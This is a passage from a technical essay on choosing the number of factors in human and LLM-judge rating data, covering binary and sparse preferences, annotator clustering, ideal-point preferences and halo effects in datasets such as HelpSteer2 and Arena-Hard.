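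The same thing can happen in a table of people and comparisons. Nearly everyone agrees on some comparisons, while others split people evenly, and a comparison of the first kind can't correlate strongly with one of the second. Swapping which answer comes first changes the signs of the correlations but not the eigenvalues, so it doesn't help.

The usual remedy is the polychoric correlation. It assumes that a continuous, normally distributed judgment lies behind each rating, and that the annotator answers yes when this judgment passes a threshold. The calculation has two steps:

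1. Turn the share of yes answers to each question into a threshold on a normal curve. A question that 90 percent of answers pass has a threshold of −1.28 standard deviations, and one that 10 percent pass has a threshold of 1.28.
2. For each pair of questions, find the correlation between the underlying judgments that best reproduces the observed table of yes and no.

When there are only two categories, statisticians call the result a tetrachoric correlation. In the example it is 1 for every pair, so the false factor disappears.

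A tetrachoric correlation is noisier than an ordinary correlation between continuous scores. If the easy and hard questions were unrelated, we would expect nine of the 100 answers to pass both instead of ten, so a single answer separates no relationship from a perfect one. When two questions are unrelated and each splits the answers evenly, the standard error of a tetrachoric correlation is about 1.6 times that of an ordinary one. When each splits them 90 to 10, it is about 2.9 times as large. In these two cases, 200 rows of yes-or-no data estimate the correlation about as precisely as 81 and 23 rows of continuous data.

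A stopping rule has to allow for the extra noise in tetrachoric correlations. With 200 rows of twelve unrelated continuous ratings, the largest eigenvalue can reach about 1.55. With tetrachoric correlations between evenly split yes-or-no scores, it can reach about 1.86. Parallel analysis can account for this if the analyst generates random yes-or-no scores with the same splits as the real data and computes tetrachoric correlations for them too. The empirical Kaiser criterion and the chi-square test use formulas for continuous data, so they may count noise as factors.

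Software also usually estimates each tetrachoric correlation separately, so the estimates may not form a valid correlation matrix. When they don't, some eigenvalues are negative. All the eigenvalues must still add up to the number of ratings, so the positive ones add up to more than that number.

Ordinary correlations avoid the extra noise but make the factors look weaker. If annotators gave the twelve ratings from earlier as yes or no, with answers split evenly and a correlation of φ = 0.5 between factors, the second and third eigenvalues would fall from 1.49 to 1.35. The nine eigenvalues that contain only unique variance would rise from 0.51 to 0.67. So when questions are equally difficult, the main risk of using ordinary correlations is missing a factor.

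### Simulations with two to six categories

Two simulation studies by Finch, from 2023 and 2025, share the title *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain*. The 2023 study took its question difficulties from a real mathematics test, in which about 99 percent of test takers answered the easiest question correctly and under 1 percent the hardest. All the stopping rules used tetrachoric correlations.

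When five questions measured a single factor, parallel analysis found the correct number of factors in 60 percent of samples with 200 rows, 67 percent with 500, 80 percent with 1,000 and 100 percent with 2,000. When it was wrong, it kept too many. With three real factors and five questions for each, it kept 4.1 factors on average at 200 rows and 3.0 at 2,000. The accuracy at 2,000 rows is suspiciously high, because some of the simulated factors had a population eigenvalue of only 1.09, and parallel analysis based on principal components should usually miss such factors. The study may have used a version based on common factors.

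The chi-square test never gave the right number of factors. With 30 questions and three real factors, it kept about 20. A likely reason is that the test assumes the smaller sampling error of ordinary correlations, so the extra noise looks like poor model fit.

The empirical Kaiser criterion instead kept too few factors. With five questions per factor and factors that correlated at 0.75, it never found the right number and kept 1.2 factors on average. The binary data probably contributed little to this error, because the second and third population eigenvalues in that condition are between 1.09 and 1.16, barely above the criterion's minimum of 1. With ten questions per factor they are at least 1.54, and the criterion was right 94 percent of the time. Finch also tried a vote among this criterion, the comparison data method and the Hull method, with ties going to the smallest number of factors.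 The vote was right in 95 percent of samples with ten questions per factor and in none with five.

In the 2025 study, Finch compared ratings with two and four categories and found no significant difference in accuracy. But the study's yes-or-no questions all split the answers evenly, so the result doesn't apply when questions differ in difficulty, which is what produces difficulty factors. When factors correlated at 0.8 and loadings were 0.65 or lower, even the best rules were right at most about 40 percent of the time. When there was only one factor, NEST tended to find extra ones, more often with twelve questions than with six.

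Goretzko and Bühner did find that the number of categories had an effect. They simulated 760,000 datasets with one, four or six factors and 250 or 1,000 rows, and used polychoric correlations for most of the rules. In half the designs, most ratings fell at one end of the scale, as happens when annotators give nearly everything a four or a five. The table shows the percentage of datasets in which each rule was right.

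| Rule | Two categories, even | Two categories, skewed | Five categories, even | Five categories, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | 43 | 39 | 60 | 54 |
| Parallel analysis, common factors | 73 | 65 | 84 | 76 |
| Comparison data | 55 | 52 | 74 | 69 |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 65 | 63 | 65 | 65 |
| Factor Forest | 80 | 74 | 92 | 84 |

Much of the gain came from adding a third category. With even thresholds, parallel analysis rose from 73 percent with two categories to 80 percent with three, but only to 84 percent with six. A developer who offers "about equal" as a third choice may therefore get much of the benefit of a longer scale, as long as annotators use that choice.

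With two even categories, the Kaiser rule kept 1.7 factors too many on average. Parallel analysis kept 0.5 too few, the empirical Kaiser criterion 0.8 too few and comparison data 1.7 too few. In Finch's 2023 study, parallel analysis kept too many factors, so binary data don't always bias a rule in the same direction. The results may differ because Finch's questions varied widely in difficulty, while Goretzko and Bühner apparently gave all the variables in a dataset the same thresholds. The number of variables per factor may also matter. Many of Goretzko and Bühner's datasets had six factors with only four variables each, and rules tend to miss factors in that design even with continuous data.

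The Factor Forest did best, although its training data were continuous. Its accuracy on binary data depended heavily on sample size. With skewed thresholds, it was right in 84 percent of datasets with 1,000 rows.

### Mostly empty tables

When ratings are missing, an analyst can compute each correlation from the rows that contain both ratings. Suppose each rating is missing at random with the same probability. If 25 percent are missing, 56 percent of rows contain any given pair. If 90 percent are missing, only 1 percent do.

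Preference data can be much sparser. If 1,000 annotators each judge 50 comparisons chosen at random from a pool of 10,000, the table of people and comparisons is 99.5 percent empty. Each comparison has about five judges, and two comparisons share 0.025 judges on average. More than 97 percent of pairs of comparisons have no judge in common, so the analyst can't compute a correlation matrix or use any rule that starts from one.

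The analyst could instead fit a factor model directly to the 50,000 recorded choices. In the cross-validated model described earlier, each annotator has a score on every factor, and each comparison has a loading on every factor plus an intercept. That makes 43,000 quantities to estimate with three factors and 54,000 with four, which is more than the number of choices. Cross-validation would probably choose very few factors, however many ways people really differ, because the data couldn't support more.

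The missing-data simulations are much milder. *Factor Retention in Exploratory Factor Analysis With Missing Data* (Goretzko, 2021) removed 10 or 25 percent of the entries from continuous data with clear factors. With all available pairs of ratings used, common-factor parallel analysis found the right number of factors in 98 percent of datasets, the Factor Forest in 97 percent and component parallel analysis in 91 percent. The comparison data method was right in only 66 percent and tended to keep too many factors, possibly because it imitates the distribution of each rating, which missing entries can distort.

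Some analysts fill the gaps with predicted values, which is called imputation. Goretzko found that the best method depends on the stopping rule. The accuracy of comparison data rose to 96 percent when an ensemble of decision trees predicted the missing values, but fell to 55 percent when the values came from similar rows matched by a linear regression. The Factor Forest was just as sensitive in one of the harder designs, with 250 rows, 48 variables and 25 percent missing. Its accuracy was 99 percent with the trees, 93 percent without imputation and 39 percent with the regression.

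In Goretzko's simulations, it made little difference whether entries were missing by chance or in a way that depended on the recorded ratings. But entries can also be missing for reasons that the data don't contain. For example, people who dislike poetry seldom ask a chatbot for poems, so their opinions of its poems are missing because of what those opinions would be. Goretzko didn't simulate this kind of missingness, which could hide a real difference between people or create a false one between groups who judge different kinds of request.

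Chen, D'hondt and colleagues, in *Factor Retention in Exploratory Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, removed far more entries, up to 90 percent. They simulated 300 to 800 people answering 300 to 800 questions right or wrong, with one to eight factors. They drew 720,000 test datasets, with equal numbers missing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent of the entries, and used tetrachoric correlations. The last column gives the average error when each question depends on one factor.

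| Rule | Right, one factor per question (%) | Right, all factors per question (%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser | 0 | 0 | 162 too many |
| Parallel analysis | 0.5 | 5.6 | 89 too many |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 1.8 | 10.0 | 67 too many |
| MAP | 71 | 81 | 0.6 too few |
| Boosted decision trees | 78 | 87 | 0.1 too many |

Missing data can't be the main reason why parallel analysis did so badly. One fifth of the datasets were complete, and even if all its correct answers in the one-factor-per-question design came from these, it was wrong on more than 97 percent of the complete datasets. The shape of the tables is a better explanation. In a complete table of pure noise with as many columns as rows, about 39 percent of the eigenvalues are above 1, which would count as over 200 factors for 550 questions. Tetrachoric correlations add more noise, and thresholds from continuous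 random data would be too low for them. Chen and colleagues call the result surprising and cite a study by Guo and Choi in which parallel analysis was right 83 to 100 percent of the time, with 30 or 60 questions, at most three factors and no missing data.

Missing data hurt the rules that otherwise worked. When each question depended on one factor, the accuracy of the machine-learning methods fell from almost perfect on complete data to about 10 percent when 90 percent of the entries were missing. With that much missing, only three to eight people answered both questions in a pair, too few to estimate a correlation. MAP also became much less accurate once more than half the entries were missing. Exploratory graph analysis couldn't identify any groups of questions in 95 percent of the datasets where each question depended on one factor.

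MAP's success is unlikely to carry over to a short rating form. With four ratings per group, the negative partial correlations that count against the right answer are −1/3. Chen and colleagues had at least about 37 questions per factor, so in the comparable case their negative correlations were no larger than about 1/36 in size. The decision trees had a different advantage, since they had learned from data simulated in the same way and could never return more than eight factors.

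### Very large samples

A company may have a million rated answers with only a dozen ratings for each. With that many answers, chance hardly affects the results. At φ = 0.8, component parallel analysis still misses two of the three factors behind the twelve ratings. The common-factor version finds all three, but it also starts to find minor factors as its thresholds fall towards 0.

Suppose one question about style and one about tone have similar wording, and this raises their correlation from 0.39 to 0.51. In the correlation matrix of the twelve ratings, with shared variances on the diagonal, the fourth eigenvalue then rises from below zero to about 0.02. With 2,000 rows, the fourth eigenvalue from random data averages about 0.05, so common-factor parallel analysis usually won't count the shared wording as a factor. With 100,000 rows, the threshold is below 0.01, and the analysis counts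 a fourth factor. That factor is real, but it reflects only similar wording, so it isn't worth training a system on.

Parallel analysis found 21 factors where theory suggested 6, which *Teaching Software Metrology* attributes to the large size of its dataset. But the dataset had only about 1,000 rows, and the largest random eigenvalue was 0.27, so the thresholds weren't yet close to zero. The table had 21 variables, so the analysis kept as many factors as there were variables. Eight of the factors had negative eigenvalues, which passed because the matching random eigenvalues were even lower. The last was −0.18 against a threshold of −0.20. Keeping only positive eigenvalues would have reduced the count to 13. The case therefore shows a problem with how software applies the common-factor version of parallel analysis, more than a problem with large samples.

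With binary data, it isn't clear that more rows help. Parallel analysis improved steadily with sample size in Finch's 2023 study. But in Guo and Choi's study, according to Chen and colleagues, the accuracy of several component-based versions fell by 5 to 30 percentage points when the sample grew from 500 to 1,000. Goretzko and Bühner also found that the accuracy of common-factor parallel analysis fell slightly with larger samples when there was one factor and the ratings were skewed. This may be because polychoric correlations are slightly wrong whenever the underlying judgments aren't normally distributed. A larger sample reduces the noise but not this error, which can then look like a small factor.

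### Repeated prompts and annotators

Parallel analysis assumes that each row is independent of the others. In feedback data, one annotator may supply hundreds of rows, and several rows may contain answers to the same prompt. Ratings from the same annotator resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ratings. None of the simulations above included this clustering.

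For two unrelated ratings, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let each annotator contribute $m$ of the $n$ rows, and let $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ be the shares of each rating's variance that lie between annotators. The correlation between the ratings is then as noisy as if there were only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_x\rho_y}$$

independent rows. Suppose 20 annotators rate 100 answers each, and 30 percent of the variance of every rating lies between annotators. The 2,000 rows are worth about 200. If 200 annotators rate ten answers each, the same number of rows is worth about 1,100. Recruiting more people is therefore a better way to reduce this noise than asking the same people for more ratings.

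When ratings are clustered by annotator, an analyst who enters the full count of 2,000 rows will get thresholds that are too low. For twelve ratings, the upper edge for random data is 1.16 with 2,000 independent rows, but if the clustered rows carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, noise can produce eigenvalues of about 1.5. The analyst will therefore probably keep too many factors. Shuffling each column separately doesn't fix this, because it scatters each annotator's ratings across the table and makes the rows independent. Shuffling whole blocks, so that one annotator's scores in a column stay together, would preserve the dependence, at least when annotators have rated equal numbers of answers.

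Clustering can also add a factor that is real but doesn't describe the differences between answers that the analyst wants to measure. If some annotators are more generous than others, all their ratings tend to be higher, which produces a factor for generosity. Subtracting each annotator's average from their ratings removes this factor, provided that annotators judged similar sets of answers. Prompts can have the same effect, because an easy prompt tends to get answers that are good in every respect.

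Comparisons from a single prompt overlap even more. Four answers make six pairs, but the difference between answers A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so only three of the six rows contain new information. Nine answers make 36 pairs but only eight independent differences. An analyst who counts every pair as a row will again set the thresholds too low.

### When people want a middle amount

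Factor analysis assumes that each rating rises or falls steadily with the factor. This suits correctness, since people always prefer fewer errors, but not length, since people may find an answer too short or too long. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced a model for preferences like the one for length. It gives each person an ideal point and assumes that they prefer the option closest to it.

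Suppose three people have different ideal answer lengths, and each rates a short, a medium and a long answer. Code the lengths as −1, 0 and 1, and let each rating be minus the squared distance between the answer's length and the person's ideal.

| Person's ideal | Short answer | Medium answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | −1 | −4 |
| Medium | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Long | −4 | −1 | 0 |

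People differ in only one way, in the length they like. But the correlation matrix of the three columns has eigenvalues of 1.85, 1.15 and 0, so the Kaiser rule counts two components. The algebra shows why. If a person's ideal is $x$ and an answer's length is $t$, the rating is

$$-(x-t)^2=2tx-x^2-t^2.$$

The term $t^2$ is the same for everyone. The other two terms vary from person to person, one with $x$ and one with $x^2$, so a linear method needs a separate factor for each. The $x$ factor separates people who like short answers from people who like long ones, and the $x^2$ factor separates people with moderate tastes from people with extreme tastes in either direction.

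Wijbrandt van Schuur and Henk Kiers warned in 1994 that factor analysis often turns a single dimension of this kind into two factors. More data won't remove the extra factor, because it isn't noise. It is large when people's ideals lie among the answers they rate, as in the table. If everyone's ideal were far beyond the longest answer, everyone would prefer longer answers, and the extra factor would almost vanish.

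Comparisons can remove the extra factor, because subtracting one rating from another cancels $x^2$, which is the same for every answer. The long answer's rating minus the medium one's is −3, −1 and 1 for the three people, and the medium answer's rating minus the short one's is −1, 1 and 3. Both differences rise by 2 with each step in the person's ideal, so they correlate perfectly and the table of differences has one dimension. The cancellation is exact only when dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, and it requires knowing how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. If the data record only which answer won, difficulty factors can bring the extra dimension back.

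### What comparisons and rankings remove

Subtracting one answer's ratings from another's removes anything the two answers share. If the same annotator rated two answers to the same prompt, the annotator's generosity and the prompt's difficulty cancel out. If these caused much of the correlation between factors, the factors become easier to tell apart, and component-based rules should miss fewer of them.

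Rankings add a constraint that can create false factors. When someone ranks four answers, the ranks always add up to 10, so moving one answer up must push another down. If people rank the answers at random, the ranks of any two answers correlate at −1/3, and the eigenvalues are 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 and 0. Ordinary parallel analysis shuffles each answer's column of ranks separately, so the rows of its comparison data no longer add up to 10. In a large sample its thresholds are close to 1, and three factors would exceed them even though the rankings are random. Shuffling the ranks within each person's row would keep the constraint and give the right comparison.

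Ranking can also erase a dimension. Suppose annotators record only how strong each of the twelve qualities is compared with the answer's average across all twelve. At φ = 0.8 this removes the largest eigenvalue, 5.61, which reflected how good the answer was overall. After the analyst puts the scores back on a common scale, there are two eigenvalues of 1.69, nine of 0.96 and one of 0. The Kaiser rule then gives two factors instead of one. These are real differences between substance, style and tone that the overall level had hidden, but the scores no longer show how good an answer is overall.

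## Do separately rated qualities measure separate things?

When annotators rate each quality on its own scale, their ratings also reflect how good an answer is overall. In published data, this overall level is often the largest dimension and sometimes nearly the only one. It could come from the answers, since a good answer tends to be good in several ways, or from annotators who form one impression and repeat it on every scale.

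### What people's ratings have in common

NVIDIA has published two datasets in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. In the first, HelpSteer, each answer had one annotator. For the second, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from at least three annotators per answer and kept the three that agreed best. The last column shows how well annotators agreed, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

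| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness are almost the same rating. The correlation matrix for these two ratings alone has eigenvalues of 1.94 and 0.06, so one direction carries 97 percent of their variance. The definitions partly explain this, because the guidelines define helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and count completeness as part of correctness. Annotators can still rate the two differently, though such cases must be rare in the data. In one example from the guidelines, "No" and a full sentence are equally correct answers to a yes-or-no question, but the full sentence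 gets one point less for helpfulness.

In HelpSteer2, verbosity is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness, and annotators agree about it fairly well, so it isn't just noise. The ratings therefore have at least two dimensions. Whether complexity adds a third depends on how strongly it correlates with verbosity. Coherence is harder to interpret because its average was 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room for it to vary with the other ratings.

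Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important in HelpSteer2 because nearly all the answers were coherent. But averaging three ratings also removes noise, which raises correlations, and helpfulness varied more in the second dataset than in the first.

The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness is too high for an annotator's errors on the two to be independent. If one rating has a reliability of 0.79, the average of three has a reliability of 3(0.79)/(1 + 2(0.79)) = 0.92. With independent errors, the two averages couldn't correlate above 0.92, even if they measured exactly the same thing. The correlated errors are a sign of halo, the tendency of an overall impression to pull an annotator's separate ratings together.

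But this overlap explains little of the correlation. Even if the errors were identical, the parts of the ratings that annotators agree on would have to correlate at about 0.94. (The calculation treats agreement as reliability and assumes that the published scores are averages of three ratings.)

Other ratings overlap less. The questionnaire in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) asks people to rate AI output on five qualities, with two oppositely worded questions for each. Across 386 evaluations, correlations between the five scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.72, with the highest between factual accuracy and source reliability. The two questions about each quality correlated at only 0.65 to 0.79, so the scores are somewhat unreliable. Correcting for this raises the highest correlation from 0.72 to about 0.84, so factual accuracy and source reliability are less distinct than the uncorrected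 figure suggests.

Sometimes the quality that correlates least with the others is the most important one. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports ratings of 11,892 answers for correctness, completeness, practicality and safety. Practicality and safety correlated at 0.63, but correctness correlated at only 0.17 with completeness and even less with practicality and safety. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 2.04, 0.97, 0.72 and 0.27, so the Kaiser rule and component parallel analysis both keep one component. That component mostly combines completeness, practicality and safety, so an analyst who kept only that one would lose most of the information about correctness.

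### How many factors can a few ratings show?

GPT-4, rather than people, gave the ratings in UltraFeedback. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) describes the four rated qualities, each scored from 1 to 5, and uses them in two pairs, helpfulness with instruction-following and honesty with truthfulness. This grouping is natural, but an exploratory factor analysis of four ratings can't confirm it, however the ratings correlate.

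The reason is a shortage of correlations. With $p$ ratings there are $p(p-1)/2$ of them. A model with $m$ factors has $pm$ loadings, but rotating the factors changes the loadings without changing the fit, so only $pm-m(m-1)/2$ of these quantities are free. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the degrees of freedom used in the chi-square test:

$$\frac{(p-m)^2-(p+m)}{2}.$$

For four ratings, this number is 2 with one factor and −1 with two. For five ratings, it is 1 with two factors and −2 with three, because the three-factor model has to estimate twelve quantities from ten correlations. When the number is negative, many different sets of loadings generally fit equally well, and the data can't show that the model is wrong.

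| Ratings | Most factors with nonnegative degrees of freedom |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 12 | 7 |
| 30 | 22 |

An analyst can get around the limit by assuming in advance which pair each UltraFeedback rating belongs to. The model then has five quantities to estimate (four loadings and one correlation between factors) from six correlations, so it can fail to fit the data.

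The number of factors also isn't the number of separate qualities. If annotators rated four unrelated qualities once each, the ratings wouldn't correlate, and there would be no factors. A quality needs several ratings of its own before it can appear as a factor.

### Three factors from five ratings

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, factor-analysed GPT-4o's judgments on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests in which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's. They asked GPT-4o for a separate verdict on each of five qualities, collected 12,000 judgments and converted them to a five-point scale. They kept three factors, which they named Quality, Accuracy and Brevity. The last column gives each rating's communality, the share of its variance that the three factors explain.

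| Rating | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Communality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.809 | 0.574 | 0.103 | 0.995 |
| Completeness | 0.839 | 0.359 | −0.308 | 0.928 |
| Style | 0.805 | 0.332 | −0.327 | 0.866 |
| Conciseness | −0.103 | −0.023 | 0.598 | 0.369 |
| Safety | 0.097 | 0.179 | −0.020 | 0.041 |

Five ratings can't identify three factors. Feuer and colleagues chose three by keeping components with eigenvalues above 0.75. Multiplying out their loadings gives approximate eigenvalues of 2.82, 1.01, 0.94, 0.15 and 0.09. The Kaiser rule would keep two components, though the second barely exceeds its cutoff of 1. Component parallel analysis would probably keep one, because even unrelated ratings would have a second eigenvalue of about 1.01 in a table of this size.

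The eigenvalues drop clearly after the third, so three components summarize the table well, but that doesn't mean three factors produced the ratings. The second and third components consist mostly of the safety and conciseness ratings, neither of which correlates much with any other rating.

Two factors are enough to match all ten correlations to within 0.02. The first is correctness itself, so every other rating's loading on it equals that rating's correlation with correctness. The second has loadings of 0.45 on completeness, 0.46 on style, −0.56 on conciseness and 0 on safety. The only error larger than about 0.001 is in the −0.03 correlation between safety and conciseness, so the third factor has almost nothing else to explain.

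The details of the two-factor solution aren't trustworthy either, because it gives correctness a communality of exactly 1, at the edge of a Heywood case. The published communality of 0.995 has nearly the same problem. It leaves only 0.5% of the variance for everything specific to the correctness rating, including the judge's errors, and a language model's ratings probably contain more error than that.

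The factors explain only about 4% of the variance in safety ratings (a communality of 0.041). Feuer and colleagues infer that safety measures something almost entirely independent of the other ratings. They may be right, but a rating that was noisy or hardly varied would also have a low communality. More than half of Arena-Hard's requests involve coding, according to Wang and colleagues, so there may be few differences in safety to detect. To find out whether safety is a separate factor, researchers would need several ratings of it, on requests where some answers are dangerous.

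The result also depends on whether each row of the table is a single judgment or a model's average. In the same study, Feuer and colleagues took four judges' scores for whole models and correlated each quality with the overall score across models. The average correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. Safety is nearly unrelated to the other qualities in single judgments, but it correlates with the overall score once the judgments are averaged by model. Averaging removes much of what is particular to one answer and leaves the differences in quality between models.

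In a follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges rate answers on the same five qualities. Most pairs of qualities had rank correlations above 0.93. They call this factor collapse and conclude that the judges produce a nearly one-dimensional signal. But their comparison included models as different as OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and GPT-4. A very weak model's answers are probably worse in almost every way, so some of the correlation may reflect real differences in the answers.

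A single overall impression doesn't explain their other results. If one impression determined every rating, the five ratings should predict the overall verdict well. The ratings explained 74 percent of the variance in the verdict for GPT-4o-mini, but at most 13 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Some of the gap may come from formatting, because about 13 to 17 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts in those tests were unreadable, and the analysis recorded them as ties.

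Feuer and colleagues also had judges score one quality at a time. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, so they argue that scoring all five together didn't cause the problem. However, the ranking could stay the same whether or not the five ratings of a single answer became more distinct.

More ratings allow more factors, but choosing the number is still hard. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) analysed 30 metrics, enough for up to 22 factors. Four eigenvalues were above 1, the cutoff used by the Kaiser rule, and the models with three and five factors had Heywood cases, so the study preferred four. It also tested a five-factor theory, in which the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006. A real correlation can't exceed 1, so the data didn't support separating those two. Four factors plausibly describe this dataset,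 but the Kaiser rule tends to keep too many components when there are many variables, and Heywood cases can have causes other than a wrong number of factors.

### One overall quality, or annotators who don't separate qualities?

Halo can make several unrelated qualities look like one. Suppose answers vary in four uncorrelated qualities. If an annotator rated each one perfectly, the correlation matrix of the ratings would have four eigenvalues of 1, and there would be no common factors. Suppose instead that the annotator rates each quality halfway between its true level and the average of all four. Every pair of ratings then correlates at 0.43, and the eigenvalues are 2.29, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.57. The Kaiser rule and parallel analysis both find one dimension.

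The matrix would be the same if the answers' qualities really did correlate at 0.43 and the raters showed no halo. Every stopping rule that starts from the correlation matrix would then give the same number in both cases, and collecting more answers wouldn't help. But in the halo case, a developer who replaced the four ratings with their average would lose distinctions that exist in the answers, whereas without halo the average would at least measure something the qualities share.

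Some evidence shows that the number of factors depends on who is rating. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had language models assess themselves on seven scales and used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors for each model. Most models' ratings had two factors, but several models, mainly smaller ones, had ratings with only one. The scales were the same, so either the smaller models didn't distinguish what the larger ones did, or their ratings were too noisy to show it.

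A model's ratings of different qualities can be less correlated than people's. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of AI-written feedback for students, people's ratings of several qualities correlated positively across 200 cases. A model's ratings of 2,000 cases were nearly uncorrelated for most pairs of qualities. People's overall impressions may have influenced their ratings of each quality (the halo effect), or the model may have missed real connections or given noisy ratings.

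Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found that people and language models also depart from an overall quality score on different qualities. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, fitted a statistical model that gives each summary one level of quality, and looked for ratings far from what that level predicted. Language models gave such ratings much more often than people did for consistency with the source article, and much less often for coherence. Replacing people with language models may therefore change which qualities seem to need their own dimension.

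### The essay audit that reversed

Comparing halo in people and models is difficult even in a careful study. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models score 977 Portuguese school essays on five competencies. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between the prediction errors for a rater's five scores.

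The models averaged 0.26. Sunkavalli compared them with trained people who had scored English essays on different traits, and who averaged 0.15. The gap just exceeded the 0.10 that the study had set in advance as the threshold for evidence of more halo in models.

Sunkavalli then asked eleven of the models to score the English essays on the same traits as the people, and analysed all the scores together. The comparison reversed:

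| | Models, median | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of English essays | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Second set of English essays | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The people's scores hadn't changed, but their measured halo rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, probably because eleven models now outweighed two people in deciding how good each essay was. If a person rated an essay higher overall than the models did, all of that person's scores were above the prediction, which looks like halo even if the person judged every trait carefully. Sunkavalli regards the question of which raters separate the qualities better as unresolved, which seems right, since neither comparison answers it.

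### What would tell the two readings apart?

Researchers can change one quality of an answer and see which ratings move. If they insert a false statement and change nothing else, the correctness rating should fall and the style rating shouldn't. If the style rating also falls, the annotator isn't judging the two qualities separately.

Feuer and colleagues made edits of this kind in 2024. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score from the judge by 13 percent. Rewriting the answers sarcastically, with instructions to leave the facts alone, lowered it by 96 percent. These results show what affects the judge's overall score, but measuring halo would require knowing whether sarcasm also lowered the correctness rating.

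The test proves little unless the edited quality's own rating also responds. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims, and people decided which edits changed how far a claim went beyond its evidence. Judges set to keep their verdict after about 95 percent of harmless edits changed it after only 32 percent of the edits that mattered. A judge like this could seem free of halo just because its verdict responds to so few edits. Some edits also rightly affect two qualities. For example, a false statement about drug doses makes an answer both less accurate and less safe.

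Edits show whether annotators can separate qualities, but not how often the qualities occur together in ordinary answers. For that, researchers can give each quality to different annotators. Suppose a rating's variance has four sources: 0.3 from the answer's overall quality, 0.2 from the particular quality, 0.3 from one annotator's impression of that answer, and 0.2 from noise. The correlations are then:

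| Pair of ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same annotator, different qualities | 0.6 |
| Different annotators, same quality | 0.5 |
| Different annotators, different qualities | 0.3 |

Here, halo accounts for half of the correlation between a single annotator's ratings of different qualities. Without halo, the first and last numbers would be equal. For HelpSteer2, the earlier calculation predicts that having different annotators rate helpfulness and correctness would lower the correlation between the two ratings only slightly, from 0.94 to between 0.86 and 0.92.

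With model judges, the closest equivalent is a separate request for each quality. Sunkavalli tried this with six models on 125 essays, and the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. So asking for all the scores at once caused about half of the halo. The rest could come from an impression the model forms again each time it reads the essay.

Researchers should assign annotators to qualities at random, because groups of annotators can differ in what they measure. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model judge's scores on SummEval's 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings but at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings, although each group's combined ratings were reliable. If experts rated correctness and crowdworkers rated style, the two qualities could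 look separate only because the groups had different standards.

Having different annotators rate each quality removes the effect of one person's overall impression, but not of an impression they share. If confident writing makes everyone overrate correctness, ratings of confidence and correctness will still correlate across annotators. Editing the tone of a response while keeping its facts the same would reveal this bias, because its correctness ratings would change.

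### Models with a general factor

Instead of choosing between one overall dimension and several separate ones, an analyst can fit a model that contains both. In a general-factor model, each rating depends on a factor $g$ that affects every rating and a factor $s$ that affects only its own group:

$$x=a\,g+b\,s+\delta.$$

For the twelve-quality example with φ = 0.8, $a$ is 0.63 and $b$ is 0.31. Ratings from the same group then correlate at $a^2+b^2=0.49$ and ratings from different groups at $a^2=0.39$, as before. The general factor accounts for 39 percent of each rating's variance and the group factors for 10 percent. Analysts could agree on every correlation and still count one dimension, three correlated dimensions, or four dimensions (one general and three specific). The two percentages are more informative than any of these counts.

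Fitting such a model without extra assumptions takes at least three groups with several ratings each, more than HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback has. Fitting the model also doesn't explain what $g$ is, because real overall quality and halo both raise every rating. If several annotators rate each answer, an analyst can add a factor for each annotator's impression, which separates the halo specific to one annotator from what annotators share.

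*From Many Voices to One* applies a related approach to model judges. Its method, CARE, combines several judges' scores in a statistical model with one unobserved variable for true quality and others for influences the judges share, such as a preference for longer answers. This could separate a shared bias from quality, which using different annotators can't do. It works only if the assumptions that distinguish the quality variable from the others are correct. Editing answers is one way to check those assumptions.

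## How many preference directions does a reward model's representation hold?

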